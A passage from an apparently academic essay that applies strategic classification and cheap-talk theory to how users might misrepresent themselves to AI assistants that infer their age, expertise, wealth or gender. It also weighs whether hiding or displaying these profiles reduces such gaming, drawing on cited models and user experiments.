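All of this assumes that people want acceptance whether or not they qualify. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) argue that this assumption is too narrow in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. A lender makes predictions about its applicants, who want a favourable answer, but a shop that recommends coats makes predictions for its customers, who want an accurate one. Customers who adjust what they tell the shop are trying to help it recommend the right coat.

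Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned when some rule does at least as well after users respond to it as the best possible rule would do if nobody responded. In their simplest version, each user has a belief about their own label that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and changes their features so that the system assigns the label they believe is correct. If these changes take no effort or money, the system is right as often as users are about themselves, with probability $1-\varepsilon$.

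Letting users pin their own gender would be a great improvement, since TalkTuner often misclassified women and nearly everyone knows their own gender. The case for letting users pin their expertise is weaker, because people often misjudge how much they know. A user who pins "expert" in good faith could get explanations she can't follow.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also ran a simulation using 290 people's ratings of 40 coats each. The simulated users adjusted their profiles to fit coats they had already tried. A system trained to expect these adjustments was up to 6.4 percent more accurate than one trained in the usual way, and even the usual system benefited from them. A system whose incentives align with its users' should therefore explain clearly how it works, so that they can adjust their profiles well. It is much less clear whether openness helps with loans and similar decisions.

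Most personalisation by assistants appears to be aligned with users' interests. A vegetarian who asks for recipes, for example, has no reason to pose as a meat-eater. There is a little evidence that users see it this way. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations, people seemed to disclose more to personalised assistants than to unpersonalised ones, most consistently when the assistant had a memory. Participants in *Power of Words* (2025) found a chatbot's questions about them reasonable because they expected more information to bring better help. But that chatbot had been built to extract private information, so users can be wrong about whose interests a system serves. Both results concern how much people disclose, and provide little evidence about whether what they disclose is true.

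### When users want different labels

Even users who want to mislead an assistant may not all want the same label. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) give each person a number $r$, which can be negative, for how much they value a positive label. They cite the rules for COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. People who could work from home or had paid leave wanted a test, while some low-income people without leave preferred to avoid one because a positive result could cost them their wages.

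Users can have a similar reason to misrepresent their wealth in a profile display. One user wants to be classified as "upper" to hear about direct flights, and another as "lower" to avoid luxury recommendations.

A stricter threshold no longer helps in this situation. Suppose again that scores are evenly spread and the cost is 5 per unit, with the true boundary between modest and wealthy users at 0.5. At every level, half of the users want the assistant to think they are wealthy and half want it to think they are modest. With a threshold of 0.5, 10 percent of all users falsely pass as wealthy and 10 percent falsely pass as modest. With a threshold of 0.7, nobody falsely passes as wealthy, but 20 percent falsely pass as modest. The total is 20 percent at both thresholds and at every threshold in between.

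Sundaram and colleagues found that the best linear rule can be harder to compute when people's preferences are mixed than when everyone wants to be misclassified. A computer can find the rule efficiently if all unqualified people want acceptance and all qualified people want refusal, but the problem is NP-hard if preferences are arbitrary.

A person's preferences can also change with the question. The father who pins "child" to get a simple explanation of fractions will want the adult setting back when he asks about his mortgage. If he forgets to change it, he gets one better answer and then several worse ones. Those worse answers are also a manipulation cost, and for a profile that persists between conversations, they could easily outweigh the effort of typing something false.

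Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, analyse a drawback of misrepresenting oneself under a transport policy. An authority pays people to cycle, and pays more to those who seem to prefer driving, since they need more persuading. In a simulation based on London travel choices, the authority paid habitual drivers £0.90 per trip and habitual cyclists nothing. A cyclist might therefore pose as a driver, but the authority learns each person's profile from their past trips, so the cyclist would have to drive much of the time.

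The benefit of posing in round $t$ is the gain from higher payments minus the cost of acting against one's own preferences. Araldo and colleagues proved that posing cannot pay as long as

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{I}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

where $C$ is the lowest cost of posing for one round, $R$ is the difference between what the best and worst payments are worth to someone who is posing, and $I$ measures how much a single choice can reveal about which profile someone has. If the two profiles are hard to tell apart, $I$ is small and the pose takes longer to pay off. In the simulation, honest cyclists did better than those who posed. When the authority simply believed whatever people said about themselves, posing paid.

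With a pin, an assistant is like an authority that believes everyone. The user declares a profile and can change it back before the next question. A read-only display is closer to the London simulation, but still not very close, because a cyclist has to sit in traffic to pose as a driver, whereas a user can pose as a clinician by typing a few words in a separate conversation. The comparison fits best when an assistant builds its profile from months of real requests, because a user faking that history would have to ask for a lot of help they don't need.

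### When lying costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be checked. Much of what users tell assistants about themselves is cheap talk. Kartik (2003) showed in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that as the cost of misreporting shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to profiles that users can change with a word or a click.

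The main result on when people gain by misrepresenting themselves comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender can't credibly report an exact value, only which of several ranges it falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the messages can convey.

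Suppose an assistant tries to match its explanations to each user's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. Users are spread evenly over that scale, and each wants explanations pitched 0.1 above their true level. If the assistant asked users for their exact level and believed them, everyone would add 0.1. Once the assistant corrected for this, users would have a reason to add more, and the numbers would no longer indicate their expertise.

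Two broad labels can still work if users below 0.3 call themselves beginners and everyone else calls themselves experienced. The assistant pitches its explanations at the middle of each range, 0.15 and 0.65. A user at 0.3 wants explanations pitched at 0.4, which is 0.1 above their level and equally far from both. Anyone below 0.3 does better as a beginner and anyone above it does better as experienced, so nobody gains by lying. But if users wanted explanations pitched 0.25 or more above their level, some would gain by lying under any pair of labels. On this reasoning, users' own reports are more believable when a profile display offers a few broad settings than a fine scale.

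When interests are directly opposed, messages convey no information. If an assistant asks whether the user is over 18 and withholds answers from anyone who says no, adults and minors who want those answers will all say yes. Economists call this babbling, a term that *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also uses for uninformative messages between language models. The opposite case in economic theory is verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that people in those models can withhold information but cannot lie. Showing an identity document comes close to this, unlike typing a sentence in a chat.

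Cheap talk theory assumes that the listener knows what the speaker wants and discounts the message accordingly. The models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested did not obviously do this, since a biography they couldn't check was enough to change their answers. Lying to such an assistant can work much better than the theory predicts, at least until its developer adjusts for it.

### Which entries are worth falsifying

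Users have a clear motive to game an assistant when a label would get anyone better treatment, whether or not it is accurate, and when they can't get the same treatment by asking. The second condition rules out many cases, because asking for simpler explanations or cheaper hotels is easier than pretending to be a child or poor.

| Entry and its use | Label that users want | Motive to game |
|---|---|---|
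| Age, to withhold adult content | "Adult", for nearly everyone who wants the content | Strong for minors |
| Profession, to release specialist information | "Professional", for everyone who wants the information | Strong for laypeople |
| Wealth, to set a price or discount | Whichever label is cheaper | Strong, if an assistant ever does this |
| Education, where a low estimate brings errors or refusals | Anything but "low" | Moderate, since saying nothing may be enough |
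| Wealth, to choose recommendations | Differs between users and questions | Weak |
| Age or education, to set the level of explanation | Usually the true one | Weak |
| Gender, to choose a form of address | Usually the true one | Very weak |

These are predictions from the theory and from the earlier experiments on how answers change. Direct evidence on what users want from each entry is scarce, and an assistant can use the same entry for several purposes. If it uses one age estimate both to withhold content and to choose its vocabulary, a fifteen-year-old who passes as an adult also gets explanations written for adults. This may deter some teenagers from lying about their age, but probably not many, since they can ask for a simpler version.

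The education row is unusual because an operator could remove the motive for misrepresentation. A less educated user who hides that fact is trying to get the correct answer that everyone else gets, and the operator presumably wants to give it. If the model stopped treating less educated users worse, they would gain nothing from a false entry. This doesn't work for age restrictions, which exist to treat minors differently.

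### Pretending and improving

A refused applicant can also try to become qualified. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) separate gaming from improvement by asking whether changing someone's features also changes the quality that the system is meant to predict. They proved that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem, because knowing which features correlate with the quality isn't enough. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) builds this distinction into the learning method, which accounts for both the features people change to get a better classification and any real changes in outcomes that result.

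*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares studying for an exam with cheating in it. Improving usually takes more effort than pretending, but in this model it also tends to raise the score further. Someone just short of the pass mark may prefer to cheat because a small boost is enough, while someone further below may need to study to have a good chance of passing. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that a firm which anticipates both responses sets a stricter threshold, and that this can push people from cheating towards studying. A strict threshold, which burdened honest clinicians in the medical example, can therefore do some good where people are able to improve.

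For an assistant, this applies mainly to knowledge and skill. A patient who reads about her condition and then uses the right terms will raise the assistant's estimate of her medical knowledge, and the higher estimate will be correct. Another patient could copy the same terms from a website without understanding them. Their messages might look identical, but the second patient would get an answer she can't use, so she has a reason not to copy the terms.

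Users can change many of the cues that affect their profile without changing the trait being estimated. Removing an emoji, for example, changes only the estimate of their gender. Fixing typos raises the education estimate without making the user more educated, though it may also improve the answer by making the question clearer. Users can in principle become wealthier or more educated, but hardly anyone would take a degree to get better treatment from a chatbot.

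Age is the extreme case, because no effort changes it. A stricter age threshold can only make it harder for minors to pass as adults, and for adults whose writing seems young to be recognized as adults. A sixteen-year-old who wants the withheld answer can wait two years, find it somewhere else or pretend to be older.

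## Whether hiding the classification reduces gaming

A company that worries about gaming could keep its users' profiles secret. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of firms that rely on secrecy. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, does not publish its exact formula, and Google keeps changing its secret search ranking. Secrecy works well if people who don't know a rule leave their features unchanged, but if they guess at the rule, hiding it can cause more errors than publishing it.

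### The case for secrecy

In the medical example, clinicians score above 0.5 for clinical knowledge, and nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. Suppose the operator hides the threshold and nobody changes how they write. A hidden threshold of 0.5 then makes no errors. The best published threshold, 0.7, also makes no errors, but many clinicians have to add jargon to reach it, which they don't have to do when the threshold is hidden.

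Suppose the operator expects some gaming and sets the hidden threshold at 0.7, while users believe it is 0.5. Clinicians who score between 0.5 and 0.7, who make up 20 percent of all users, think they already qualify, so they change nothing and the assistant refuses them. Laypeople who score between 0.3 and 0.5 add enough jargon to reach 0.5, but the assistant still refuses them.

The errors depend on both the threshold and what users believe about it:

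| What users know or believe | Errors with a threshold of 0.5 | Errors with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator publishes the threshold | 20% wrongly admitted | none |
| Hidden, and nobody changes anything | none | 20% wrongly refused |
| Hidden, and users believe it is 0.5 | 20% wrongly admitted | 20% wrongly refused |
| Hidden, and users believe it is 0.6 | 10% wrongly admitted | 20% wrongly refused |
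| Hidden, and users believe it is 0.69 | 1% wrongly admitted | 20% wrongly refused |
| Hidden, and users believe it is 0.75 | none | 5% wrongly refused |

With the strict threshold, believing the threshold is 0.69 does as much harm as believing it is 0.5, because everyone who adjusts their writing aims for exactly 0.69 and falls just short. Real people would probably leave themselves a margin, which would prevent many of these refusals. Overestimating the threshold does less harm, because people who aim too high still pass and only those who think the target is out of reach give up.

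In this example, hiding the lenient threshold never does worse than publishing it. Hiding a threshold does damage when the operator has made it strict because they expect gaming.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this combination of a strict rule and secrecy. They define the price of opacity as a classifier's error when its rule is hidden minus its error when the same rule is published:

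$$\text{price of opacity} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

Here $f$ is the rule, $\hat f$ is what people believe the rule to be, and $\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)$ is the share of people whom $f$ misclassifies after they have responded to $\hat f$. In the table, hiding the strict threshold raises this share by 20 percentage points if users believe the threshold is 0.5. Hiding the lenient threshold lowers the share by 10 points if users believe the threshold is 0.6, so the operator gains from secrecy in that case.

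Anyone who gets past a hidden rule could also have got past it knowing the rule, probably with less effort, so hiding a rule can only turn acceptances into refusals. Each of these refusals adds an error if the person was qualified and removes one if they were not. The price of opacity, meaning the net increase in errors from hiding the rule, is the share of people who are qualified and newly refused minus the share who are unqualified and newly refused.

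This gives a simple test for when secrecy increases errors. Secrecy can't remove more errors than the published rule makes. If it changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule misclassifies, more than half of those people must be qualified, so secrecy adds more errors than it removes. In the medical example, a published threshold of 0.7 makes no errors, so any result that secrecy changes becomes an error.

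Ghalme and colleagues simulated people who learn about a hidden rule from examples of whom it accepted and refused. In the simplest simulation, with one normally distributed feature, hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when people had very few examples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had around 100 examples, although their estimates of the rule were already nearly perfect with around 30 examples. A small error in the estimate was enough to leave many people just short of being accepted.

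The researchers also ran simulations using 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website, in which applicants adjusted features such as their available credit. Hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples of its decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. Most applicants with 1,024 examples changed their features in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough. Errors were measured against Prosper's own credit grades, so they don't show who would have repaid.

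Hiding the rule most hurt applicants with few useful contacts. Prosper's data included a social network, and in part of the simulation applicants inferred the rule from their contacts' results. One applicant would have got her loan on her true features, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She drew the wrong conclusion from their refusals, altered her application and lost the loan. Someone who relies on friends' tips about what to type to an assistant could make the same mistake.

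Publishing the rule is not always better than hiding it. Ghalme and colleagues note that a hidden rule designed without any thought of gaming can outperform the best published one. In another of their simulations, hiding the rule led to clearly fewer errors than publishing it, however many examples people had to learn from.

### How users respond to secrecy

An earlier paper, *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It defines the price of transparency as the designer's error when users know how the algorithm works divided by the designer's error when they don't. In its model, each user wants the algorithm to misjudge some trait by a certain amount, and the designer knows how much users distort their reports on average and corrects for it.

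The correction only partly works. Suppose the distortion that users want varies as much as the trait itself and is unrelated to it. The paper's formulas imply that users then build about 62 percent of the desired distortion into their reports. A designer who sorts people into two groups has an average squared error about 1.5 times as large as with honest reports.

Akyol and colleagues assume that users report truthfully when they don't know the algorithm, so openness is bound to look worse in this comparison. Ghalme and colleagues agree with them about what people do when a rule is published, but assume that users guess when it is hidden. Because these are assumptions, neither paper can settle whether secrecy works in a particular case.

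For an assistant, the answer probably depends on whether users know there is anything to guess. Someone who asks for a recipe is unlikely to wonder what the assistant has inferred about their wealth, and will write as they normally do. This is close to Akyol and colleagues' assumption. A user who is refused a dosing table, however, has reason to suspect that some rule exists. People do investigate rules that affect them this much. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

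Secrecy should therefore work best for entries that users never think about, and worst for access rules. Unfortunately, access rules are also where users have the strongest motive to game the assistant.

### Telling people part of the rule

An operator can also give true but partial information about its rule. A lender might say that it ignores collateral, or an employer that its interviews will cover certain topics. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model such disclosure as a list of candidate rules that must include the real one. People start with shared beliefs about how likely each rule is. They rule out those not on the list, then decide whether changing their features is worth the effort.

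Suppose the medical assistant uses a threshold of 0.6 but announces only that it is either 0.4 or 0.6, and users think the two are equally likely. A layperson who scores 0.45 believes they already have an even chance of access. If access is worth 1, raising their score to 0.6 has an expected gain of 0.5 but would take effort equivalent to 0.75, so they stay at 0.45 and the assistant refuses them. A clinician who scores 0.55 has the same expected gain but needs effort equivalent to only 0.25, so she raises her score and passes.

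People stop trying to reach 0.6 at a starting score of exactly 0.5, where doing so takes 0.5 in effort. All clinicians and no laypeople get access. The average burden on clinicians is 0.05, a quarter of what it was under the published threshold of 0.7. Laypeople who score between 0.3 and 0.4 lose out slightly, because they add jargon to reach 0.4 and gain nothing.

Partial disclosure has an even larger benefit in one of Cohen and colleagues' own examples. If the exact threshold is published, even the best one classifies only 55 percent of people correctly. Truthfully announcing only that the threshold is one of two values raises this to 100 percent. Partial disclosure helps because qualified people are closer to the real threshold, so a weaker incentive is enough to get them over it.

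But the operator has to know what users believe. If users of the medical assistant thought that 0.6 was four times as likely as 0.4, laypeople above 0.44 would make the effort too, and 6 percent of all users would pass wrongly. If they thought 0.4 was four times as likely, clinicians between 0.5 and 0.56 would not make the effort, and the assistant would wrongly refuse 6 percent. Choosing the best list is also NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form. Cohen and colleagues do give an efficient method for when people consider all the candidate rules equally likely.

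They also proved a more general result about thresholds at least as strict as the true boundary between qualified and unqualified people. Full disclosure never produces more wrongful refusals than any partial disclosure, and disclosing nothing never produces more wrongful admissions than full disclosure. An operator that mainly wants to keep minors away from adult content therefore has some reason to stay silent, while one that mainly wants every clinician to get a dosing table has reason to be open.

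### When openness leads people to improve

Publishing a rule can also benefit the operator by changing what people work on. Wang and colleagues model a firm that wants to hire talented applicants and looks at two features. One is education, which makes people more productive and takes talented applicants less effort. The other, such as wearing glasses, merely correlates with talent and is very easy to fake. If the firm hides its rule, applicants don't know which of many such features it uses, so they don't fake any of them. If it publishes the rule, everyone fakes the feature, and it stops being useful for identifying talent.

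This sounds like a clear loss for the firm, but talented applicants now need another way to stand out. Suppose that half of the applicants are talented, and that the cheap feature is present in 80 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. The wage is 1. Talented employees produce 1.5, the others produce nothing, and education adds 0.5 for anyone. Getting an education costs talented applicants 0.6 and the others 1.2. The model then gives these results:

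| | Hidden rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an education | nobody | talented applicants |
| Whom the firm hires | everyone with the cheap feature | everyone with an education |
| Firm's profit per applicant | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average gain for a talented applicant | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average gain for any other applicant | 0.2 | 0 |

The firm makes five times as much profit, and both groups of applicants are worse off. Talented applicants are now certain to get a job, but they have to pay for an education they could have done without. With different education costs, both groups get an education and the firm hires everyone. The applicants and the firm can then all gain from openness if education makes people productive enough.

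If publishing the rule doesn't lead more people to get an education, the firm can't gain from publishing it and usually loses, because it gives up a useful feature. The same applies to most entries in a user model, because a user who learns the cues will usually change only the assistant's estimate rather than the trait itself. Expertise is a possible exception because users can acquire it, but getting a dosing table from an assistant is a weak reason to study medicine.

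### Rules that change over time

The models so far have a fixed rule, whereas companies update their assistants frequently. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse an operator that can change its rule after every decision. People arrive one at a time. They know all the past rules but not the current one, so they respond to a weighted average of the past:

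$$\tilde h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + \gamma\,h_{t-2} + \gamma^2 h_{t-3} + \dots}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the previous rule, $h_{t-2}$ the one before it, and so on. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember old rules. When $\gamma$ is near 0, people respond only to the latest rule they know, and when it is near 1, they give every past rule about the same weight.

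The other important quantity, $k_{\text{in}}$, is the largest number of starting points from which people can arrive at the same set of features. For an assistant, it would be the largest number of kinds of user who could end up sending the same message.

Shao and colleagues found that hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$ or by $k_{\text{in}}$, depending on the situation. They proved that an operator cannot avoid either factor in general, and gave a method that keeps the total increase to roughly the product of the two. Nobody has yet shown whether both factors can apply in full at once. With only a few candidate rules, the operator can do better by trying them cautiously.

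The factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from people who are still following old rules. Suppose a medical assistant used to look for mentions of a hospital and now looks for correct drug names. Clinicians who have heard about the old rule keep mentioning their hospital, and the assistant refuses them. After $n$ decisions under the new rule, the new rule has a weight of about $1-\gamma^n$ in people's minds. It outweighs the old one after 7 decisions if $\gamma = 0.9$, but only after 69 if $\gamma = 0.99$. The assistant may keep making mistakes throughout those 69 decisions, even though its new rule is correct.

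The factor of $k_{\text{in}}$ comes from what the operator can learn from its mistakes. When people know the current rule and can't satisfy it, they have no reason to change anything, so the operator sees their real features. People who are guessing may have changed something anyway, so a refused message could have come from any of $k_{\text{in}}$ starting points. But the same factor appears with a published rule if people who can't pass change their features regardless, so it results from pointless changes, which secrecy encourages but doesn't always cause.

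The theorem makes strong assumptions: the operator doesn't choose its rules at random, it learns after each decision whether it was right, and at least one of the available rules would classify everyone correctly once people had responded to it. The mistake count is also for the worst possible sequence of people, so it doesn't predict how many mistakes a typical operator would make.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found another advantage of openness when an operator chooses its rules at random. They measured how many more mistakes the operator makes than the best single rule would. If the operator tells each person which rule it has drawn, the extra mistakes per person shrink towards zero as the number of people grows. If it reveals only the probabilities, the extra mistakes can remain a constant share of all decisions. Openness helps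 because the operator can occasionally announce that it will accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to misrepresent themselves, so the operator sees a person's true features and can check how every other rule would have treated them.

### Disclosing a rule and disclosing a result

All of these models are about disclosing a rule. A profile display shows only one person's result, such as "layperson", but the user gets a new result after every message, with almost no effort, and can choose what to test.

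The simulated loan applicants had to learn from examples they hadn't chosen, but a user can keep adjusting the same message. A user who could control their score precisely, and saw only whether each attempt passed, could find the threshold to within 0.01 in seven attempts by halving the range each time. Real users have much less control, but they can succeed without finding the threshold because they need only one message that passes.

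With enough attempts, showing people their results should therefore lead to much the same outcome as publishing the rule. Under a hidden threshold of 0.7, a clinician who scores 0.55 sees that the assistant has classified her as a layperson, adds some detail and gets access. Most of the extra error caused by hiding the rule disappears. But if the hidden threshold is 0.5, set without allowing for gaming, showing results lets laypeople who score between 0.3 and 0.5 learn how to get access, and the error rate rises from zero to 20 percent.

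The effect of a display on an access rule's accuracy thus depends on how strict the rule was beforehand. Most assistants probably learned to classify users from the writing of people who weren't trying to influence them, so their rules are closer to the lenient threshold. If so, adding a display is likely to let more unqualified users through, at least at first.

Partial disclosure would lose most of its benefit. The layperson at 0.45 stayed put because the threshold might have been 0.4. After a single refusal, they know it is 0.6, and reaching it is now worth the effort of 0.75. Once everyone has learned this, laypeople between 0.4 and 0.5 get access, and 10 percent of all users pass wrongly. The trade-off between the two kinds of error probably still holds for a strict rule, because qualified and unqualified users can both learn from their results. A display should reduce wrongful refusals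 and may increase wrongful admissions.

The size of the increase that Shao and colleagues found does not carry over to assistants, which rarely get feedback on whether a user really was a clinician. But outdated advice is a realistic problem, since tips about what to type can circulate long after an update has made them useless. Displaying the classification helps because a user who follows an old tip can see immediately that it no longer works. In the model's terms, the display reduces the effect of people's memory of old rules.

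A user who can pin "clinician" by hand doesn't have to discover which words suggest clinical knowledge, so hiding that part of the rule achieves nothing. The operator can still hide how that entry affects answers. That may stay secret longer, because users have to compare answers to work it out, and answers vary for many reasons besides the profile. But then honest users can't tell which mistakes in their profile are worth correcting.

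Hiding the whole profile would prevent any gaming, but it would also prevent users from correcting errors. For an entry like gender, which most users want the assistant to get right, corrections would probably far outnumber attempts at gaming.

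## What people do when they know how they are being judged

A profile display could lead mainly to corrections or mainly to gaming, depending on how people respond to it. The theory assumes that people change what they show when doing so benefits them, and that they do it well. Experiments have tested versions of both assumptions. It helps to consider willingness, skill and motive separately, because someone can be eager to influence a system but bad at it, and a skilled person may only want to fix a mistake.

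### TalkTuner's participants

The closest evidence comes from the 19 people who tried TalkTuner. Chen and colleagues recruited eleven women and eight men, most of them students or researchers and nine with doctorates. Each asked for help with an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with the plain chatbot, one with a read-only profile beside the chat and one with pins added to the profile, thinking aloud as they worked.

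Participants especially liked the pins when the profile was wrong. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses because the model had classified him as a woman. He would have welcomed advice based on the stereotype for men. Five participants said, without being asked, that they preferred pinning to describing themselves in the prompt. One was glad not to have to "type a super long prompt with all my information".

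Many also used the pins to explore what-if scenarios, and nearly half the participants noticed biased answers. One woman said she got caught up in wondering what answers other people would get. She found that the chatbot gave her better answers once she pinned her gender as male, and she was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Another woman, who had also tried the male setting, asked the chatbot why it hadn't recommended hiking when she said she was a girl.

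The woman had found that a false entry in her profile got her better answers, a discovery that would make gaming possible. But a single session can't show whether she would have kept the entry, gone back to an accurate profile and worse answers, or stopped using the chatbot.

An experiment on gaming would need to show the profile to a random half of its participants, learn everyone's real attributes from another source, and compare how far each group's profiles were from the truth. It would also need tasks in which users could benefit from a false profile. All of TalkTuner's participants saw the profile, and someone choosing an outfit has little to gain from a false one. People may also be less inclined to misrepresent themselves while explaining their choices to a researcher. The study does suggest that similar people would use a display. On a seven-point scale, participants' average ratings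 were 6.1 for wanting to see the profile and 6.0 for wanting to use the controls.

### Willingness to change one's behaviour

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, randomly varied what people knew about a music player that was learning about them. The team built the player, which had buttons to like, dislike or skip a song. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

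Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the team told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The team told a control group nothing new. The "likes" group rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many as the 6.4 rated by the "listening time" group, though the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. The control group's average was roughly halfway between the two.

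The team also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped about three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. Apparently they gave up some listening to teach the algorithm what they liked.

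Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain all of the results. The "listening time" group rated fewer songs than the control group, although nobody had mentioned ratings to them. And participants who expected recommendations didn't know that the researchers had told others something different.

Knowing what the algorithm paid attention to had about the same effect on people's behavior whether or not they expected recommendations. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they were acting purely in their own interest. If they had used that knowledge only to get better songs, it should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Habit may be part of the explanation, since most participants used music platforms regularly and may have treated this one like any other.

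Both younger and older participants changed their behaviour, but those over 35 tended to rate more songs while younger participants skipped more. Frequent users of music platforms reacted more strongly to the promise of recommendations, giving 4.7 extra ratings compared with 1.5 for occasional users.

The experiment is good evidence that people will change their behavior for an algorithm, but much weaker evidence that they will mislead it. Someone who rates twice as many songs may be rating all of them honestly. The player also chose its songs at random during the sessions, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's efforts would have worked.

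Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms on the platforms they use or "hide" things from them. About 47 percent clearly said yes, 28 percent said no and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten sessions and the share of clear yes answers varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

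### Guessing what the judge wants

The participants in the music experiment had some information about the algorithm, but people often have to guess how they are being judged. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examines what people assume about an AI that assesses them, mostly for jobs or college places. The 13,342 participants in its twelve studies learned whether an AI or a human would assess them, but not what the assessor was looking for.

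In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. On seven-point scales, those who expected an AI assessor described their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that analytical traits mattered in the assessment.

Another study included a group who described themselves without any mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People made themselves look more analytical for either assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI. This comes closer to measuring misrepresentation than the music experiment, though the baseline is still people's own opinion of themselves.

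If an employer had accepted everyone who scored above 6, 27 percent of the participants would have got the job only under AI assessment. Some of them probably crossed that threshold by chance, since people rarely answer a questionnaire exactly the same way twice.

People can easily exaggerate on a questionnaire when nothing depends on their answers, so Goergen and colleagues also ran a study with a real prize. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and truthfully told them that the ranking would decide who could join an exclusive research pool. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if a person puts them all at the top, and to 18 if they favour neither kind. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a small difference equivalent to moving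 one analytical trait up two places.

Two more studies show that beliefs about the assessor drive the effect. In one, some participants first considered whether the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, and then presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. In the other, participants wrote down a reason an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, then described themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human assessor did.

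A display could therefore prevent some misrepresentation as well as cause some. People already adjust their behavior to what they think an AI rewards, and accurate information might show them that they don't need to. General knowledge of AI may not be enough to stop them. In a representative sample of 1,166 Americans, neither AI literacy nor everyday use of AI significantly changed the effect, though the effect was stronger among younger people.

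The evidence from real applicants shows a similar pattern but is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised an event-planning job on Upwork, a platform for freelancers, in two versions, one of which named AI as the assessor. Among the 278 applicants, those who saw the AI version described themselves as slightly more analytical (4.41 compared with 4.02), but the team could not fully randomise who saw which version. In a survey of 1,421 people who had played a recruitment company's assessment games, those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them were slightly more likely to say they had adapted their behaviour (a correlation of 0.12).

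None of this shows that the applicants were wrong about what an AI assessor values. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested that better in *When an AI Judges Your Work* by having both AI and human judges grade the same work. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each, and asked for captions that were interesting and accurate and showed effort. About half of the workers expected ChatGPT to grade them, and the rest expected a graduate student. A caption in the top 30 percent for its picture earned an extra dollar.

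| | Workers who expected a human judge | Workers who expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time spent on a caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from human graders, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote more in less time than those who expected a human. ChatGPT gave them lower grades, while the human graders gave them slightly higher ones. But when Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave higher grades to people who had expected a human, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. Adjusting for length isn't ideal, since the judge people expected affected how much they wrote.

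An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about one point with human graders and half a point with ChatGPT. Yet the workers who expected a human grader had written shorter captions. Almog and colleagues suspect that these workers thought people would prefer concise writing, but did not ask them.

Some of the difference may have come from how much care workers took rather than from strategy. Workers said a high score would make them happier if it came from a human (4.41 on a five-point scale) than from ChatGPT (4.09). People may likewise write less carefully to an assistant because only a machine will read their messages. If so, they probably make more typos, and a display would at least let them see how those typos affect their education entry.

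### How well people do it

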